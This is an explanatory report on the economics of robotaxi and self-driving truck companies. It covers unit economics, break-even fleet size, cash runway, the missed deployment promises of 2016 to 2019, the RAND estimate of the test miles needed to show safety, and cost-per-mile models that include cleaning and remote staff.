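# The economics of self-driving car and truck companies: promised deployments, revenue and cash flow

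## How a self-driving company earns and spends money

Self-driving companies develop cars and trucks that a computer drives on public roads. A vehicle that needs no driver should carry people or goods for less because it saves wages, an argument that promoters in the late 2010s put in dollars per mile. Companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on developing these vehicles, and most still spend far more cash than they take in. In *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) put the world's fleet of robotaxis (self-driving cars for hire) at about 8,000 in 2025, spread over some 20 cities, mostly in China and the United States. Self-driving trucks began commercial work on American public roads in 2025.

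### Rides, freight and licensed software

A self-driving company can sell rides, haul freight, or license its driving software to a business that owns the vehicles. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, sells rides through an app, as do Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai in China. A company that runs its own fleet must also pay for cars, depots, electricity and insurance.

Freight haulage works in much the same way, with a shipper or trucking firm paying by the mile. Aurora Innovation, a truck developer in Pittsburgh, is about to move from haulage to licensing. In its filing for the second quarter of 2026, Aurora (2026) described an early phase in which it owns or leases the trucks and carries the freight itself. Later, customers are to own the trucks and subscribe to the software for a fee per mile. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026), in *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光*, reported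 target prices of more than $2 a mile for haulage and more than $0.85 for the subscription. Aurora would give up over half of its revenue per mile but would no longer have to buy and run trucks. The company expects high margins from the switch, which does not begin until 2027.

### Driver assistance is a different product

Car makers also sell driving software to private motorists, and nearly all of it is driver assistance. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a chart from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 0 to 2 the person in the driver's seat is driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals". At Levels 3 to 5 the system does all the driving while it is switched on.

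A Level 3 car can drive itself in some conditions but may hand control back to a person. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system that let drivers take their eyes off a motorway in dense traffic, provided they could take over again at ten seconds' notice. It dropped the feature from its latest model update in early 2026. This report calls a car driverless only if nobody in it is responsible for driving, so Level 3 cars don't qualify. Robotaxis without staff aboard are Level 4, which means they can drive with nobody in the car responsible, but only within a service area, meaning the roads, hours and weather in which the company lets them run.

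Whether a car drives itself or only assists its driver determines who supplies the labour. The IEA estimates that about half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 could steer and control their speed at the same time, but all of these systems still need an attentive driver. In a private car, that driver is unpaid. A taxi company's drivers account for more than half of its total costs, and driver assistance saves none of that. A robotaxi with a safety monitor, an employee on board who can intervene or stop the car, doesn't save it either, because the operator pays the monitor's wage as well as the cost of the sensors.

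### The work that remains

Removing a taxi's driver eliminates the job of driving, but it also reveals several other jobs that the driver did unnoticed. For *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (2023), Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston took 11 robotaxi rides, interviewed 13 experts and traced who performs each task in a taxi service.

| Task | Ride-hailing with drivers | Robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Vehicle |
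| Cleaning, refuelling or charging | Driver | Service technician |
| Answering riders' questions | Driver and app | Remote worker and app |
| Help after a breakdown or crash | Driver | Field agent who travels to the car |
| Remote monitoring and advice | Nobody | Remote worker |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic, who also looks after the sensors |

Waymo added electricians, security guards and depot managers to the list in its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), who had asked seven American operators about their remote staff. Landymore (2026) reported in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that former drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft now clean and service Waymo's cars.

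When a car meets something it cannot interpret, such as an odd road closure, it sends a query to a remote assistant, who answers it or suggests a path. The car continues to drive itself. Tesla is a partial exception, since its letter to Markey says staff may steer a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That comes to a little under two minutes of remote labour per ride.

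The figure is encouraging, but it covers only one row of the table and doesn't show how the need for help changes as a fleet enters streets that are harder to drive. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) give a fuller estimate in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*. In their model, a shift from taxis to robotaxis cuts frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent. Labour remains a significant cost, but total operating costs are lower than those of a taxi.

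### The accounts of a small company

Larkfield, an invented company, runs 100 robotaxis in one city. Each car takes $90,000 in fares a year, so Larkfield's annual *revenue*, the money customers pay it, is $9 million. Each car also has direct costs of $70,000 a year, made up of $50,000 for charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance and remote assistance, and $20,000 for wear, because a car costs $100,000 and lasts five years. Subtracting these costs from the fares leaves $20,000 per car. This is the car's *contribution margin*, which goes towards the company's other costs. Accountants call this arithmetic for a single car, ride or mile *unit economics*.

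Most of the remaining spending goes to research, engineering, mapping and management. These are *fixed costs*, which hardly change with the size of the fleet. Larkfield spends $50 million a year on them.

| Larkfield, one year | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 9 |
| Direct costs | −7 |
| Contribution from all cars | 2 |
| Fixed costs | −50 |
| **Operating loss** | **−48** |
| Wear on the cars (a cost, but no cash leaves this year) | +2 |
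| Purchase of 40 new cars | −4 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−50** |

The *operating loss* is the amount by which operating expenses exceed revenue, before interest, tax and investment gains or losses. *Free cash flow* is cash from operations minus spending on vehicles and other long-lived assets. The two can differ widely when a company buys thousands of cars in one year, because it pays for them immediately but spreads their cost over several years of operating results.

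Aurora's accounts follow the same pattern as Larkfield's on a larger scale. In the second quarter of 2026, Aurora took in $2 million and spent $7 million on providing the service, $211 million on research and development, and $50 million on sales and administration. The operating loss was $266 million, and research and development made up almost four-fifths of the spending. About $60 million of the expense was pay in shares, which uses no cash.

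Contribution margin needs more caution than the other terms, because each company chooses which costs to count as direct. If Larkfield left out wear, its margin per car would double to $40,000 without any change in the business.

### How many vehicles it takes to break even

Call the yearly fixed cost *F*, the yearly contribution per vehicle *m* and the number of vehicles *N*. The fleet contributes *N* × *m*, and the company breaks even when that equals *F*:

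*N* = *F* / *m*

With fixed costs *F* of $50 million and a margin *m* of $20,000 per car, Larkfield needs 2,500 cars to break even, 25 times its current fleet. A company with fixed costs of $1 billion and the same margin needs 50,000 vehicles, more than six times the number of robotaxis in the world in 2025. Buying that fleet would cost about $3.5 billion at $70,000 per vehicle, the IEA's approximate figure for a recent Waymo vehicle.

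The answer is very sensitive to *m*, because *m* is a small difference between two large numbers. If competition forces fares down by a tenth, each car brings in $81,000 in fares instead of $90,000, *m* falls to $11,000, and the billion-dollar company needs about 91,000 vehicles. If each car is instead busier, earning a tenth more in fares but needing $3,000 more for charging and cleaning, *m* rises to $26,000 and the fleet shrinks to about 38,500. This is why Kaplan and colleagues found that competitiveness depends most on yearly mileage and on utilization, the share of a vehicle's available time that it spends carrying paying passengers or freight. Empty miles, driven without a paying passenger or load, add wear to the car but earn no revenue.

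When *m* is below zero, a company cannot break even at any fleet size. With a loss of $5,000 per vehicle and the same $1 billion of fixed costs, it loses $1.005 billion a year with 1,000 vehicles and $1.25 billion with 50,000. Managers may still expand the fleet if they believe that growth will raise *m*, through cheaper cars or more vehicles per remote worker. That belief is reasonable for a very small fleet but less so later, at least for labour, because companies in the Kaplan model reach economies of scale relatively quickly.

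Fixed costs also rise as a company expands to new cities. The consultancy BCG estimated in *Here at Last* that an operator must invest $15 million to $30 million to start commercial service in a new American city, mostly in software, connectivity and mapping. Ten new cities would cost $150 million to $300 million before they brought in any revenue. Ride-hailing companies avoided most of this expense because their drivers brought their own cars and already knew how to drive.

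### What a year's delay costs

A self-driving company has to pay its engineers whether or not it has rides to sell. If a company with $1 billion of yearly fixed costs launches a year late, it spends another $1 billion, as much as 50,000 vehicles contribute in a full year at $20,000 each. It can hardly lay off the engineers while it waits, because they are most of what the company has and rivals would hire them.

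The same arithmetic applies to a pause. If Larkfield took all its cars off the road for a year, it would lose their $2 million contribution, plus any rent and insurance it could not cancel. That loss is small compared with the $50 million it would spend anyway, so most of the cost of a pause comes from the time it takes, during which that spending continues.

A company's *runway* is how long it can operate before it runs out of money, calculated by dividing the cash it has by the cash it uses each year. Larkfield has $150 million in the bank and uses $50 million a year, so its runway is three years. The company plans to finish a new version of its software in two years, show investors the results and raise more money. On that schedule, it would start talks with $50 million left, enough to operate for another year while it negotiates.

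If the software is finished a year late, Larkfield will have the same product but no money left. If the managers see the delay coming at the end of the first year, they will have $100 million to cover two more years of work and the year of talks. They would have to cut spending by a third, from $50 million a year to about $33 million, and the cut would fall mostly on the engineers who are already late. Otherwise they could ask for money early, with little to show, or launch before the engineers are satisfied.

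How long a company's cash will last changes as it raises money and adjusts its spending. In late 2024 Aurora expected to use $175 million to $185 million a quarter and to have enough money to last well into 2026, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary* (2024). By the middle of 2026 the forecast had risen to $190 million to $220 million a quarter, and Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for positive free cash flow. Aurora then held nearly $1.2 billion, enough to last until about the end of 2027 at the forecast rate. That leaves very little room for delay unless the company sells more shares.

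### Who pays in the meantime

Until a self-driving company's free cash flow turns positive, someone else has to fund the shortfall. A parent company can do so for longest, and it sets no date for repayment. Alphabet pays for much of Waymo's spending out of the profits of its other businesses. It reports Waymo's results within a segment called Other Bets, where outsiders cannot separate them from those of the segment's other businesses. A parent stops paying when its main business weakens, its own shareholders lose patience, or an accident threatens to cost it more than the project is likely to earn.

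Venture investors buy shares in private companies, usually in rounds a year or two apart, and hope each round will value the company more highly than the last. They manage other people's money and must return it, commonly within about ten years. A missed launch date uses up some of that time and leaves the company without the evidence that would justify a higher share price. If no new investor will lead the next round, existing investors tend to stop investing too.

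A public company can usually still raise cash when investors have doubts, but its share price falls and it has to sell a larger part of itself to raise the same amount. In the second quarter of 2026, Aurora sold about 30 million new shares at an average of $7.50 and received $215 million after costs, slightly less than it uses in a quarter. At half the price, it would have had to issue twice as many shares. A company that funds itself this way has a strong interest in good news, because a higher share price means it can pay for the next year of research by selling fewer shares.

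Lenders are the hardest to persuade before a company makes money. They receive interest but no share of the company's success, so they want steady cash flow or property they can seize. Cars, trucks and depots can secure a loan, but unfinished software is poor security. Lenders stop lending when the borrower breaks the terms of the loan or the vehicles lose resale value, and they may decline to renew a loan that falls due. Larkfield, which spends $50 million a year, could pay interest only from money its shareholders had invested.

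## 2015 to 2019: The promised dates and what they assumed

A self-driving company with no revenue has little to offer investors besides a prototype and a promised launch date. Between 2016 and 2018, two car makers, two ride-hailing companies and Waymo named years by which driverless cars would carry passengers in large numbers. Elon Musk made similar promises for Tesla in those years, as did several truck developers. None of the five companies in the table met the dates or numbers it had promised.

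| Date | Promise or forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May to September 2016 | Uber, internally: 13,000 self-driving cars in 2019, a figure it soon raised to more than 75,000 | Uber never ran a driverless service of its own and agreed to hand the unit to Aurora in December 2020 |
| August 2016 | Ford: a high-volume car without steering wheel or pedals, in ride-hailing service in 2021 | No driverless service in 2021; Ford stopped funding its developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
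| September 2016 | Lyft: most rides in driverless cars within five years | People still drove nearly all Lyft rides in 2021, when Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Toyota |
| November 2017 | General Motors (GM): driverless taxi fleets in several big cities in 2019 | No launch in 2019; GM's subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years, starting in 2020 | About 3,000 vehicles of all kinds in early 2026 |
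| May 2018 | Waymo: up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, starting in late 2018 | Waymo retired its minivans in 2023, having bought a small fraction of that number |

Some of these promises were firmer than others. Ford and GM gave launch dates, while Waymo said it would buy "up to" a certain number of cars, which left it free to buy fewer. Lyft published a forecast, and Uber's figures came from planning slides that outsiders saw only because of a lawsuit.

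### What the companies announced

Ford planned to use its car in ride-hailing fleets before selling it to the public, as Durbin reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (2016). The company's press release, which Electrek (2016) reprinted, said Ford would double its Silicon Valley staff and work with four start-ups. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* reported that nearly three dozen companies were developing self-driving cars, and BMW and Volvo had also chosen 2021 as their target date.

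In his September 2016 essay *Lyft Co-Founder*, John Zimmer, who co-founded Lyft, forecast that driverless cars would soon provide most of the company's rides. He expected them to run on fixed routes in 2017, on changing routes at under 25 miles per hour in 2018, and with full autonomy after that. He also thought private car ownership would end in large American cities by 2025. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) noted that he did not explain exactly how Lyft would get there so fast.

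GM gave investors its 2019 date at a meeting in San Francisco. Its president, Dan Ammann, told them that a self-driving car could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, according to The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017). GM averaged about $30,000 in revenue per car sold. The Associated Press reported that the self-driving cars would have no human backup driver and that GM expected to make money from them quickly. Ammann attached a condition, quoted in The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*: "If we continue on our current rate of change".

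Waymo's plans were the largest. Fortune (2018) reported that its chief executive, John Krafcik, said 20,000 Jaguars could in theory give a million trips a day. That is 50 trips per car, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, with no time to charge the car or drive it to the next passenger. In early 2026 Waymo's cars averaged about 19 trips a day. The order for 62,000 minivans was about a hundred times the 600 that Chrysler's parent had delivered by then, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. Together the two orders came to 82,000 vehicles, ten times the number of robotaxis worldwide in 2025.

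### Uber's forecasts in court

In 2017 Waymo sued Uber, alleging that a former Waymo engineer had taken trade secrets to Ottomotto, a start-up Uber bought in 2016. The companies settled in early 2018, and details of how Uber had planned its fleet became public a year later. The fullest account is *Rebuttal Expert Report of Walter Bratic* (Bratic, 2017), by an accountant who worked for Uber's side at $625 an hour.

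In May 2016, Uber's planners used a model called Rubicon to project 13,000 self-driving cars for 2019, and by September they projected more than 75,000. The company also expected to run cars without safety monitors by 2020, according to Fast Company, quoted in Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn't believe in Uber's self-driving taxis* (2019). FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* dates the 75,000 cars to 2022 instead, and mentions an early 2016 presentation that projected a profit from self-driving cars by 2018. In March 2017, Uber actually had 43 active cars, which drove themselves about 20,000 miles a week with staff on board, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*.

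In a January 2016 slide, Nina Qi, a corporate development manager at Uber, estimated how much extra profit the company would make if buying Ottomotto brought its cars to market one or two years sooner. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Excluding Michael Wagner, Restricting Use of Financial Evidence at Trial* gives Qi's results, in present value (what future profits are worth today).

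| Cities covered by 2022 | One year sooner | Two years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | $836 million | $1.69 billion |
| 30 | $1.585 billion | $2.61 billion |

The judge, William Alsup, called these "sky-high numbers". Uber was then spending about $20 million a month on self-driving cars, or $240 million a year. Even with only 13 cities, launching a year earlier was worth about three and a half times that annual spending. Managers who believed the slide had good reason to spend more to launch sooner.

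### What investors thought the dates were worth

In May 2017 Morgan Stanley estimated that Waymo could be worth $70 billion, more than GM or Ford (Shen, 2017, *Google Might Be Sitting on a $70 Billion Rival to Uber*). By August 2018 the bank's estimate had reached $175 billion, the total for every business Waymo might enter, according to Pulse Nigeria. Waymo's plan at the time included ride-hailing, moving goods, work with public transport and licensing.

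The bank's analyst, Brian Nowak, valued Waymo at $45 billion, or about $60 a share, when he raised his target for Alphabet's stock to $1,515, according to *Google-Parent Alphabet Gets Price-Target Hike On Waymo Prospects* (2018). The $175 billion was never the bank's central estimate. He thought the market price at the time included little value for Waymo, which made it like a call option, a cheap bet that may pay off hugely or expire worthless. Business Insider reported that he expected the share price to respond once Waymo started its ride-hailing service later that year.

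Waymo began charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018, but kept safety monitors in the cars. In September 2019 Nowak cut his estimate of Waymo's value to $105 billion. He wrote that the bank had underestimated how long the monitors would stay and how long the service would take to spread, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo valuation slashed on autonomous vehicle tech delays* (2019).

A delay can reduce a valuation this much even if nobody doubts the eventual profits. Qi discounted future profits at 15% a year, so $115 next year counted as $100 today. At that rate, delaying profits by a little over three and a half years cuts their present value by 40%, the same percentage that Nowak cut from Waymo's valuation.

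### Five assumptions behind the dates

The companies seldom stated the assumptions behind their plans. They assumed that engineers would solve the problem of rare situations at a steady rate, that a car that worked in one city would soon work in others, and that removing the driver would remove most of the cost. They also assumed that governments would issue permits in time and that investors would wait.

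Ammann's condition about the "current rate of change" is almost exactly the assumption of steady progress. That assumption is weak because common problems appear much sooner than rare ones. Uber's cars drove about 20,000 miles a week in early 2017. At that rate, a situation that arises once in 1,000 miles would have come up about 20 times a week, so engineers could study it and test a fix within days. One that arises once in a million miles would have come up about once a year. A team can therefore improve quickly for several years by fixing common faults while learning very little about how long the rare ones will take.

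GM planned to open in several dense cities in the same year, and Qi's more cautious case had Uber in 13 cities by 2022. Neither schedule left much time to adapt the cars to each place. Waymo began its public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 and did not add San Francisco until 2022.

The belief that rides would be cheaper without a driver was widespread in ride-hailing. Uber's former chief executive Travis Kalanick blamed the price of a ride on the "other dude in the car", as The Star (2019) recalled. He had a point about taxis, but Uber could not test the belief in its own cars until its engineers had dealt with rare driving situations and it could remove the safety monitors.

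Permits were a serious worry in 2017. A 1967 New York law still required a hand on the steering wheel, and Waymo's safety director, Ron Medford, testified that he did not know when California would allow cars without drivers. Ford's design faced a further obstacle because federal standards assumed that a car had manual controls. According to the research organisation RAND, an exemption covered only 2,500 vehicles a year, while the industry wanted up to 100,000. Ford could hardly have sold a high-volume car under that limit.

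The need for permits did not stop the first launches. California began to accept applications for driverless tests in 2018, and until 2020 Waymo was the only company to obtain a permit. Political resistance has mattered more since the cars became able to operate without a driver. In 2026 an Uber executive named Chicago, Boston and New York as markets the industry would not win without addressing local concerns, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026).

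Investors were patient for a while. The Japanese group SoftBank announced in May 2018 that it would invest $2.25 billion in GM's self-driving unit, on the same day as Waymo's minivan order, CDRinfo reported. Uber gave up its own self-driving unit in December 2020, after five years and $2.5 billion. It had to invest another $400 million in Aurora, which took over the unit, according to Peers in *Uber's Costly Exit From Self-Driving Car Business*. Uber's car still could not drive more than half a mile without encountering a problem. Uber now offers other companies' cars, including Waymo's in Austin and Atlanta, according to Streetsblog USA (2026).

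The assumption of steady progress failed first. By 2019 Waymo had customers, vehicles on order, a wealthy parent company and a California permit, but it still kept human monitors in most of its cars. Keeping them delayed the savings on labour and used up more of the investors' money.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

Even if engineers had mastered the rare situations by 2019, they would still have needed a way to confirm it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it killed no more people per mile than human drivers do.

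Suppose the true death rate is *p* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for a very small *p* is almost exactly e^(−*pn*). A death-free run shows with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* if cars with that rate would manage such a run only 5% of the time:

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *n* ≈ 3 / *p*

In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so *p* is 0.0000000109 and *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

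Google's 55 test cars drove about 1.3 million miles on their own between 2009 and 2015, less than half of one percent of the 275 million miles the test requires. At Uber's pace in March 2017, the test would have taken more than 260 years. The 275 million miles is a minimum because it allows no deaths. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, which would take the hundred cars 20 years.

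Showing that the cars are better than human drivers is even harder. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement, again with 95% confidence. They did the same for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths. The times in brackets are how long the same hundred cars would take to drive those miles.

| Measure | At least as safe, with no failures in the test | 20% safer than human drivers |
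|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The human benchmark covers all American traffic, including motorcycles, so it is only a rough match for taxis on city streets. A lower benchmark would require more test miles. But the exact figure doesn't change the study's main conclusion that no developer could use test driving alone to show, before launch, that its cars caused few enough deaths.

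Driving 275 million miles would have been expensive but possible for a company like Alphabet. At 25 miles per hour, it would take 11 million hours. With one safety monitor in each car, at an illustrative $30 an hour, the monitors alone would cost $330 million. But a new version of the software may drive differently, and Kalra and Paddock expected that verifying each improvement would take many millions more miles.

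Waymo's 20,000 Jaguars, driving nonstop, could have covered 275 million test miles in about 23 days, but the test was supposed to justify releasing that fleet. A company could either spend years testing a small fleet or start carrying passengers on weaker evidence, such as crash and injury rates, simulations and small pilot services. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilots as an intermediate step and warned that some uncertainty would remain with any method.

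In later work, which RAND summarised in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra and David Groves found that releasing cars only somewhat safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, compared with waiting until the cars were nearly perfect. But a small safety advantage is the hardest to prove, and testing for a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles of driving. A regulator who accepted the case for early release would therefore have had to rely heavily on the developer's own judgment that its cars were already safer than human drivers.

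The RAND study appeared four months before Ford's announcement and more than a year before GM's. Ammann told investors that safety would decide when GM took the driver out, but he still gave them a target year of 2019 (Vanian, 2017, *GM Plans to Debut Self-Driving Cars for Ride-Sharing in 2019*). GM could reasonably hope to have good evidence on crashes by then, but not on deaths.

### Honest mistakes or rewards for boldness

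Overconfidence explains much of why companies promised such early dates. Uber's private forecasts were extremely bold, which would be odd if companies set ambitious dates only to impress outsiders. Ford, GM and Alphabet also spent large sums of their own money. Outside analysts made the same mistake, and Nowak later admitted which part he had got wrong. Anyone who had watched the cars improve quickly in 2015 and 2016 could sincerely expect the last problems to be solved just as quickly.

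But companies also had much to gain from an early date. GM told investors that it was in the lead and wanted to beat its rivals to market, according to Driven Car Guide's *GM to launch self-driving vehicles in big U.S. cities by 2019*. SoftBank invested six months later, though it may have been impressed by the cars themselves rather than the promised date. Ford was competing with dozens of other companies for engineers, few of whom would choose the company that expected to launch last. Ford named the same year as BMW and Volvo, although its chief executive, Mark Fields, said that it was "not in a race to be first" (Sage and Lienert, 2016, *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021*).

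Vague wording let Lyft push back its forecast with little consequence. Slides presenting Level 5, its own self-driving unit, to potential partners again promised that driverless cars would give most of Lyft's rides "within five years". Lyft had announced the unit in July 2017, so the five years would end in 2022 or later, not in 2021.

The evidence that announcements raised share prices is weaker, at least for Alphabet. If Nowak was right that investors valued Waymo at almost nothing in 2018, Waymo's announcements had done little for Alphabet's stock. Announcements more plausibly helped companies get money from partners and hire people.

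Uber's documents show that its planners knew how uncertain their projections were. Two of the three Rubicon presentations that Waymo's damages expert relied on carried a prominent warning that the results were "highly speculative", and one from September 2016 included the line "Uncertainty is high; range is wide." When Waymo's lawyer asked what breakthrough had raised the projection from 13,000 cars to 75,000, Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber's self-driving unit, named none. He described the model as "a set of knobs you turn" and said the planners changed their assumptions from one report to the next.

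The documents cannot establish what Kalanick believed, or whether anyone acted on the forecasts. Qi testified that nobody reviewed her slide and that Uber did not use it to value Ottomotto. Her testimony suited Uber, which wanted the court to ignore the numbers that Waymo's damages claim depended on. Bratic also chose his quotations to support his client's case. The documents come from one company's planners, so they are poor evidence of what executives at GM, Ford or Lyft thought.

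The case also made some of Waymo's own documents public, and these are harder to reconcile with simple overconfidence. A list of risks to the project's value included failing to solve all the software problems, failing to make the system reliable enough and losing corporate funding. A presentation from March 2017 listed about 20 major challenges to expansion, with many more expected. A year later Krafcik spoke publicly of a million trips a day, though he did say "theoretically". Before announcing the orders, Waymo's managers had written down most of the problems that later delayed them, although a company can list its risks and still expect to overcome them.

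Misjudgment best explains why the dates were wrong, and the rewards for promising an early date help to explain why companies announced a single year when their planners were working with a wide range. Competition could also favor early dates even if every company were honest. If three dozen companies guess, some will guess far too early, and those are the most likely to attract reporters, engineers and money. A more cautious company then has to explain to its investors why it will take longer than its rivals.

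## 2016 to 2020: The cost-per-mile argument for driverless taxis

The companies that promised driverless fleets also counted on driverless taxis becoming so cheap that people would use them instead of their own cars. Undercutting ordinary taxis would have opened only a small market. Keeney (2017), in *Mobility-As-A-Service*, a paper for the investment manager ARK Invest, estimated that American taxis drove 3.5 billion miles a year, about 0.1% of all miles driven in the country.

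### Forecasts of well under a dollar a mile

In 2016 the consultancy McKinsey put the future cost of a driverless taxi at 67 cents a mile, which Bloomberg described as a quarter of the price of a New York cab. Strether (2016), in *Will the Cost of a “Self-Driving Taxi” Really Be Sixty-Seven Cents*, mocked the number as "fact-like". Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019) reported that the car makers GM and Ford were counting on a cost of $1 a mile or less. GM put the cost of ride-hailing at about $3 a mile and attributed most of that to the driver, so removing the driver seemed enough to reach the target.

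Keeney's forecast was much lower, at 35 cents a mile for passengers in a driverless taxi in 2020, compared with 70 cents for a private car, $2.86 for an Uber in San Francisco and $3.50 for an average American taxi. She calculated that Waymo could have run a profitable service at about 70 cents a mile, even with $150,000 of equipment in each car, if its prototypes had been ready. She expected the equipment to cost only $1,000 to $2,000 by launch. Each taxi would also be used about ten times as much as a private car, which would spread its purchase price over many more miles.

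Keeney based her estimate of demand on Uber's 2014 price cut in San Francisco. Uber lowered its prices there by about 60%, and she estimated that the miles driven in its cars rose from 17 million to 140 million. Applying the same response to driverless taxis, she estimated that they would drive 108 billion miles in the first year if they were available everywhere in the United States, though she allowed about five years to reach that level in practice. Uber was a young company that would probably have grown quickly without a price cut, so this method very likely overstates the effect of price.

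The list of costs in her notes includes depreciation, insurance, fuel, repairs, parking and running the self-driving system, but not cleaning or empty miles. She expected remote workers to guide cars that ran into situations they couldn't handle, but the list doesn't show what their wages would add.

### What a paid mile costs

A short formula shows how much the missing items matter. If *c* is the cost of one mile with a paying passenger aboard, then

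*c* = [(*K* + *O*) / *M* + *v* + *w* / (*r* × *s*)] / (1 − *d*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *K* | Capital cost of the vehicle per year | $30,000 |
| *O* | Insurance, depot and cleaning per year | $25,000 |
| *M* | Miles driven per year | 60,000 |
| *v* | Energy and wear per mile | $0.20 |
| *w* | Hourly cost of a remote worker | $40 |
| *r* | Vehicles per remote worker | 10 |
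| *s* | Average speed | 15 miles per hour |
| *d* | Share of empty miles | 0.4 |

The car and its upkeep cost $55,000 a year, or 92 cents a mile over 60,000 miles. Energy and wear add 20 cents. A remote worker looks after ten cars, which together cover 150 miles in an hour, so the $40 hourly wage adds 27 cents a mile. The total is $1.38 per mile driven, but passengers pay for only 60% of those miles, so the cost per paid mile is about $2.31.

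The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Cost per paid mile |
|---|---|
| None | $2.31 |
| 40 vehicles per remote worker | $1.97 |
| 20% empty miles | $1.73 |
| 40,000 miles a year | $3.07 |
| One worker per vehicle, such as a safety monitor | $6.31 |

Raising the number of cars per remote worker from one to ten saves $4 a mile, and raising it from ten to 40 saves another 34 cents. Further increases would save little, since a service with no remote staff would still cost $1.86 a mile. In early 2026 Waymo had 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. A company at that stage gains more from keeping its cars busier and driving fewer empty miles than from cutting remote staff further.

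If 40% of miles are empty, a cost of 35 cents per paid mile equals 21 cents per mile driven. Energy and wear account for 20 of those cents, leaving one cent for the car, its insurance, the depot, cleaning and remote staff. Even with no empty miles, only 15 cents a mile, or $9,000 a year, would be left for these expenses. Keeney's forecast therefore depended on a very cheap car as well as the removal of the driver.

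The formula leaves out the company's fixed costs. It also treats *K* and *O* as constant, although a car that drives more wears out sooner and needs more cleaning.

### The Swiss model and the cost of cleaning

Four researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, built a much more detailed model in *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services* (Bösch, Becker and colleagues, 2018). They started with the costs of an ordinary car, from its purchase price to its tyres, and adjusted each one for automation, electric power and fleet ownership. They then added wages and interest rates, and finally speed, trip length and number of passengers. They assumed, for example, that a fleet pays 30% less for a car than a private buyer does, and that overheads are 24 Swiss francs per vehicle per day.

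Bösch and colleagues calculated a fare of about 58 US cents a mile for a driverless taxi in Switzerland. They listed services, rather than the vehicle itself, as the main cost of a shared driverless car. They doubted that shared fleets would always be the most efficient choice, because cleaning the cars could cost so much.

*Impact of vehicle automation and electric propulsion on production costs* (Becker, Becker and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to 17 cities. By its figures, a San Francisco taxi driver earns $19 an hour and carries passengers 46% of the time, at an average of 36.9 kilometres per hour. The driver therefore covers 17 kilometres with passengers in an hour, which works out to $1.12 in pay per kilometre. Since the average taxi carries 1.5 passengers, the driver costs 74.5 cents per passenger-kilometre (one passenger carried one kilometre).

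| San Francisco, US cents per passenger-kilometre | Taxi with driver | Driverless electric taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay | 74.5 | 0 |
| Cleaning | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Depreciation and battery | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Overhead and vehicle operations | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Parking and tolls | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Fuel or electricity | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Maintenance and wear | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Insurance and tax | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **93.2** | **21.7** |

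Cleaning costs almost triple and become the largest expense. A driverless car has to go to a service point to be cleaned, and passengers may take less care when nobody is watching. Becker and colleagues assumed one cleaning every 40 rides, at $19 per cleaning in San Francisco.

Becker and colleagues calculated that a driverless taxi in Austin, Texas, would cost 39 cents per kilometre, compared with 26 cents in an earlier model. They attributed most of the difference to the earlier model's assumption that everybody in the city would switch to driverless taxis and its exclusion of substantial cleaning costs. Cleaning accounted for 10 cents per kilometre in their estimate.

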